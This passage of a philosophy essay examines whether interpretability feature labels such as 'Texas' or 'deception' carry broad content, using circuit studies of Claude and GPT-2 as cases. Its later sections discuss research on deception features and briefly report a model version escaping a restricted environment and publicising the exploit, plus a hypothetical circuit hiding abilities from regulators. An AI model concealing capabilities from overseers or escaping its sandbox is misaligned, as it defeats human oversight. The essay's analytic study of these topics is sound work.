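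Suppressing the "Dallas" feature group weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" groups but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed "say a capital", the model gave an answer that wasn't a capital. They also replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt and labelled the features that took the place of "Texas" as "California". When they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" in the original prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". They conclude that the model reasons in two steps here, but also uses a direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin".

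The main part of this explanation can be written in three ways:

| Labels | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Original | "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together lead to "Austin" |
| Bare index | Group 1 activates group 2, and groups 2 and 3 together lead to "Austin" |
| Twin | "Twin Dallas" activates "Twin Texas", and "Twin Texas" and "twin capital" together lead to "Austin" |

The version with indices keeps every cause and effect that the researchers measured on this prompt. It still shows an intermediate step, but not that the step concerns the state Dallas is in, and it gives no reason to expect "Sacramento" after the swap. Researchers could recover most of the missing information by listing the texts that activate each group, and could predict "Sacramento" because that word usually follows "the capital of California is". The label "Texas" conveys the same information much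 more briefly.

With the twin's labels, the explanation still covers everything that Lindsey and colleagues set out to explain. The twin would give the same answer through the same two steps, and the same swap would change the answer to "Sacramento". But we have to replace all the labels together, because they must all be about the same world, though it doesn't matter which one. If we changed only "Texas", the explanation would have the model going from Dallas to Twin Texas, which is not a sensible inference because Dallas is not there.

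Facts about Texas matter only for explaining why "Austin" is correct. If the capital moved to Houston, the answer would be wrong, but the explanation of why the model wrote it would be the same.

Lindsey and colleagues call their short labels "very rough interpretations". For example, one feature in the "Texas" group is active on texts about law and government in Texas. The legal part of its meaning is mostly irrelevant to this prompt, though it may matter for others. The group's label therefore describes what the features contribute to this answer and omits some of what activates them.

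### A circuit with labels for operations

An older explanation has almost no labels for things in the world. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes a type of sentence that Sutter and colleagues later used. Mary and John go to a shop, John gives something to someone, and the next word should be "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3 percent of the time. The researchers traced most of this ability to 26 attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, and sorted them into seven classes.

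The three main classes of heads carry out a simple procedure. Duplicate Token Heads detect that "John" has already appeared. S-Inhibition Heads (the S stands for "subject") use this signal to turn the Name Mover Heads' attention away from the repeated name. The Name Mover Heads then attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

To find the heads, the researchers used path patching, a form of activation patching. They replaced one head's output with its output from a sentence with three unrelated names, and let the change affect only a chosen later part of the network. If the model's preference for the right name dropped, the connection mattered. To check whether the Name Mover Heads copy names, they calculated what each head's output would be if it attended only to one name, and counted how often that name was among the five tokens the head most promoted. This happened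 more than 95 percent of the time for all three Name Mover Heads, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

Labels like "Name Mover Head" carry information, just as "Texas" does. If we replaced this one with the head's index, 9.9, we would keep the patching results but lose the description of the procedure, and we would no longer know what to expect from a sentence about Priya and Tom.

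The twin test does not change these labels, however. "Duplicate token" and "name mover" would still be correct if the training texts had been about different people called Mary and John, because the labels describe operations on tokens, whoever the names refer to. The label for one class, the Backup Name Mover Heads, comes from an intervention, because these heads take over only when researchers ablate the usual name mover heads.

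This works so well partly because the sentence alone determines the right answer in this task, so researchers can explain the model's success without mentioning anything outside the text. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returned to the task partly because success is so easy to score. By contrast, a prompt asking for the capital of Texas doesn't contain the answer. The circuit therefore shows that a detailed explanation of a network can be individualist, but not that every explanation of a model's success can be.

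### Noun-number features and meaning as use

The third case is a set of sparse autoencoder features in small Pythia models. They seem to help the model choose between singular and plural verbs in sentences with a relative clause, such as "The keys that the man holds are". An interpretability researcher concluded that they act as noun-number features in this circuit, but many of them activate most strongly on texts that suggest something narrower.

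Suppose one such feature is most active on plural words for tools. If we replace the label "plural noun" with an index, we can no longer predict that the feature favours "are" over "is". A twin's label would still let us predict this, because the same words are plural nouns in both worlds. But "plural tools", the label suggested by the strongest activating examples, makes the explanation worse because it wrongly implies that the circuit is about tools, when the feature would have the same effect for any plural noun that activates it.

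Adapting a remark of Wittgenstein's, the same researcher concludes from cases like this that the meaning of a feature is its use in the network. A feature may have no label that is right in every circuit, so researchers should understand what it does before deciding what it represents.

Many programs repeat a step a fixed number of times and keep count with a variable called a loop counter. The counter has a simple, definite role, but it need not correspond to anything in the program's input or output. Someone who looked only at the inputs for which the counter was high might never guess its purpose. A network could have similar features, and the usual way of labelling features would give them a bad label or none.

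Suppose a network represents coloured shapes with three features for colours and three for shapes. A large enough autoencoder might instead learn nine features, one for each combination, such as "red square". All nine labels could be accurate, but a catalogue of them would hide that the network handles colour and shape separately.

A label may also explain less than it appears to. If a model understands dogs by activating a dog feature, we still need to explain how the feature comes to be about dogs. Similarly, if a chess player chooses a move by imagining the board, we still need to explain how the player chooses a move on the imagined board. Eventually the explanation has to reach a process that works without consulting another representation. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the knowledge in such a process tacit. A network with tacit knowledge could behave in complex ways without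 any feature for researchers to label.

This view of meaning explains the noun-number features well. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) also supports paying attention to use, with an early result that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether amplifying it will change the model's behaviour. But twin networks use their features in exactly the same way up to the output, so the view supports broad content only if use extends beyond the output, the "long-armed" sense that Harding mentions. Wittgenstein's remark was about the use of words in a language, which does extend to other people and the things they talk about, but the study of verbs gives no reason to treat features the same way.

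### Four readings of the practice

A label can mention a relation that the explanation doesn't use. A mechanic may say that a car stopped because the German fuel pump broke, although the pump's origin has nothing to do with the breakdown. Similarly, a feature's label can mention Texas even if the explanation cites only causes inside the model. On the least charitable reading, these explanations inconsistently combine individualist methods with labels from an anti-individualist psychology. The best argument for this reading is that an explanation restricted to causes inside the model can't also cite a relation to Texas, but it assumes that the explanation uses every relation its labels mention. Researchers would be inconsistent if they claimed both that internal make-up fixes the states they cite and that the content of those states depends on the surroundings, but most take no position on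 either claim.

The mechanic's remark suggests a second reading, that the explanations are individualist and the labels are convenient names. Richmond gives the best argument for it in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, although the essay is about neuroscience. If you found a computer on a beach and tried to work out how it functions, you would probably describe its circuits as adding numbers or computing AND, because you already understand the structure of arithmetic and logic and can use it as a model of the wiring. Historians similarly describe the gears of the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating astronomical relationships, in terms of the sun and moon. In Richmond's view, this helps them whether or not the gears represent the moon in a strict philosophical sense.

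The Dallas case fits this account closely. We know how cities, states and capitals are related, and the researchers use those relations as a model of which features activate which. The twin's labels would work equally well because the relations are the same. The main difficulty is that a convenient name can support only conclusions about the structure it helps us describe. Some authors want to conclude that a model is deceiving someone, and the convenience of "deception" as a name for a direction in activation space is not enough to support that conclusion.

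On a third, anti-individualist reading, a feature acts locally, but researchers classify it by its relations to the world. Fodor tries to rule this out by assuming that sciences classify things by their causal powers and arguing that those powers are internal. Wilson (1992), in *Individualism, Causal Powers, and Explanation*, replies that sciences often classify things by history or relations, as biologists do with species and sociologists with criminals. Wilson thinks Fodor's argument seems to work only because it uses "causal powers" in two senses.

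The best positive argument for the anti-individualist reading is that researchers compare features across models. A Texas feature in Claude and one in Llama have different indices and weights, yet it seems right to put them in the same class, and their relation to Texas is one thing they have in common. But both features are also active on similar texts, and researchers normally identify them by those texts without asking who wrote them. An individualist could add that classifying features by their relations is only a first step. Wilson doesn't accept this response as a general rule, but illustrates it with weight, which physicists separated into an object's mass and a gravitational relation. We might likewise separate "represents Texas" into an internal state that certain strings activate and a fact about what their writers meant, and the explanation may need only the internal state.

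On the fourth reading, interventions explain why an output occurred, and labels explain why it fits the world. Williams and colleagues provide some support when they say that content "makes sense of" the causal interactions inside a system. The best example comes from Lindsey and colleagues. They described to a model a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right abdomen, and asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model suggested visual disturbances. Features associated with preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt never mentioned it. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested decreased appetite, a symptom of bile duct and gallbladder disorders.

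With indices instead of labels, we could still explain why the model's suggestion changed, but not why the original suggestion was a good one, which depends on what preeclampsia does to people. The same is true of the model's errors. Lindsey and colleagues asked it to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and it named a famous one that he did not write. Features that are active for familiar names had suppressed the features that make the model respond that it doesn't know. This explains why the model named a paper, but to explain why the answer was false, we have to refer to who wrote that paper.

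However, labels often help with the causal half of the explanation too, as when the label "California" led researchers to expect "Sacramento". In other cases there is nothing in the world for the output to fit. When the model wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", a "rabbit" feature was active before the second line began and helped the model build up to that word. The label refers to a rhyming word and doesn't have to match any animal. The strongest objection is that fit with the world may not require broad content. As Egan argued about Putnam's twins, we can combine an internal cause with a separate fact about the surroundings. For example, the model asked about vision because of certain internal states, and this was a good question because preeclampsia can affect vision.

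Treating labels as convenient names is the simplest reading of the three test cases, provided that a name can carry information about inputs and effects. Explaining the medical case takes both the feature and facts about the world, but those facts can stay outside the feature's content.

### What would count as a tacit combination

A critic might still say that researchers tacitly combine the two views by relying on individualist evidence while drawing anti-individualist conclusions. To support this charge, the critic has to point to a conclusion that researchers actually draw, not just to labels like "Texas", and show that the conclusion follows only if the label attributes broad content. The conclusion must not follow if the label has only narrow content, even when we add the relevant facts about the world separately.

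This standard is demanding because a conclusion can depend on a label's content without depending on broad content. Such a conclusion would not hold if the label were replaced with a bare index, but it would still hold if the label were replaced with the twin's.

Lindsey and colleagues' account of danger meets only part of the standard. They say that Claude refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia because mixing the two creates a toxic gas, and they trace the refusal through features for harmful requests. Suppose a twin model were trained on texts with the same warnings, but in a world where the two liquids were harmless together and everyone was mistaken. The twin would also refuse, through the same features. In our world, the gas helps explain why people wrote the warnings, and it makes the refusal sensible. We can add both facts about the world to the internal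 explanation, so the conclusion doesn't require broad content.

### Features labelled "deception"

Claims about deception look like better candidates. Williams and colleagues explain that deceiving someone usually means intentionally causing them to have a false belief. Jokes, fiction, role play and honest mistakes can involve false statements without deception. Researchers therefore need evidence of something like an intention to conclude that a model is deceiving someone, and a feature's index alone can't provide it.

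Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, rely heavily on world-level feature labels. They instructed Llama 3.3 70B to focus on its own focus, then asked whether it was conscious at that moment. They also steered sets of two to four features with labels such as "Acts of deception and dishonesty" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". The model said it was conscious in 96 percent of trials when they suppressed these features and in 16 percent when they amplified them. They write that, taken at face value, this implies that models may be "roleplaying their denials of experience rather than their affirmations".

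If the features were identified only by index, the result would not support this conclusion, only that some features made "yes" less likely. The conclusion requires the features to represent, or at least produce, deception or role play by the model itself. A feature labeled "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" might instead be for texts about spies.

Berg and colleagues therefore looked for independent evidence. They steered the same features on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. The model's truthfulness score was 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified. This makes it more likely that the features are related to truthful answers in general. But both scores come from steered versions of the model, so amplification may simply have made its answers worse. Berg and colleagues also acknowledge that a model could imitate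 human descriptions of experience without representing the imitation as role play, in which case suppressing a role-play feature would not stop the imitation.

The twin test gives a different result from the index test. It requires a community whose texts match ours but whose word "deception" means something else, perhaps any false statement, including an honest mistake. This might work for a small set of texts, but it is hard to imagine for a model trained on dictionaries, court judgments and philosophy papers, which contain explicit discussions of the difference between lies and mistakes. So the inference depends on the features having a particular content, and may well fail for that reason, but nothing shows that the content has to be broad.

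Whether an act is deceptive can depend on the world, but this does not tell us what any feature represents. Suppose twin networks, in the same internal state, both tell a user that an office is closed on Friday. If the office is open in one world and closed in the other, only one user ends up with a false belief. The networks' intentions, if they have any, could still be identical. The surroundings affect how we classify the output, as they did when the capital moved to Houston.

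The moral importance of deception can also depend on context. Williams and colleagues imagine one circuit that hides dangerous abilities from regulators, a second that withholds the home addresses of public figures, and a third that withholds a diagnosis from a patient with chest pain and tells them to seek emergency care. Researchers might label all three "deceptive" because each conceals information. Developers should remove the first and probably keep the other two, but to know this they have to consider who is affected and what those people have a right to know.

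Several other studies draw conclusions that depend less on their feature labels. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) identifies 112 "deception features" in a small Qwen model. Suppressing the ten most common ones made every deceptive response non-deceptive. Amplifying them made 21 percent of the non-deceptive responses deceptive, but it also made half of the deceptive ones non-deceptive. This last result is odd if the features simply represent or produce deception. The paper's main conclusion is that suppressing the features is a more reliable intervention than amplifying them. That conclusion requires labeling the responses as deceptive or non-deceptive, but it would still hold if the features were only numbered 1 to 10.

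The labels in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also come from the responses. A language model judged whether each spontaneous response was honest or deceptive, and the researchers trained probes to find the difference in the activations. Whether an answer is a fabrication depends partly on the facts, so the judge uses some knowledge of the world before anyone examines the network. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) uses the cautious phrase "deception-associated features" for features whose activity reverses when the instructions change from truthful to deceptive. The phrase describes an association with a kind of instruction, which a twin network would share.

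*Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) reports signals inside a model that predicted whether it would later act dishonestly, and steering changed how often it did. The paper treats these signals as predictors of behaviour, and explicitly not as direct evidence of an intention to deceive, because the examples were labelled by observable behaviour.

Others who use the results can easily lose this caution. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that an Anthropic model is harder to control, citing features related to concealment and strategic manipulation. It also cites actions by versions of the model, such as escaping a restricted environment and publicising the exploit on public websites. These actions are evidence of risk whatever the features represent. The labels add to the case only if they describe what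 the model was doing at the time, so again their content must be right but need not be broad.

### Understanding the state of the world

The best candidate for a tacit combination is a philosophy paper, Beckmann and Queloz's *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), which argues that language models have something functionally analogous to understanding. They begin with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which they say is sensitive to the bridge, specific to it at high activations, and able to affect the model's output. They take this as a sign of conceptual understanding. Their next level is "state-of-the-world understanding", in which a model connects its features in ways that reflect facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes in the world.

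A twin network trained on texts about a duplicate Michael Jordan would produce all the same evidence, yet we would have to say that it understood the state of that other world. So if Beckmann and Queloz mean that a model understands facts about the particular Michael Jordan who played in Chicago, they need broad content or some account of how the training texts connect the model to him. Their description of the feature as responding when the bridge is "present in the input context" makes the step from text to bridge easy to miss, because the input contains only words or a picture.

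Beckmann and Queloz's argument can also support a weaker conclusion, that the connections between the model's features match the connections between things in the world. This is true of both twins, and it is enough to answer the sceptics they have in mind, who think that models only count which words follow which. Beckmann and Queloz claim only a functional analogy with understanding, so they may intend only the weaker conclusion. If so, the charge fails here as well, though it would succeed against someone who used the same evidence to argue that a model knows about our world rather than its duplicate.
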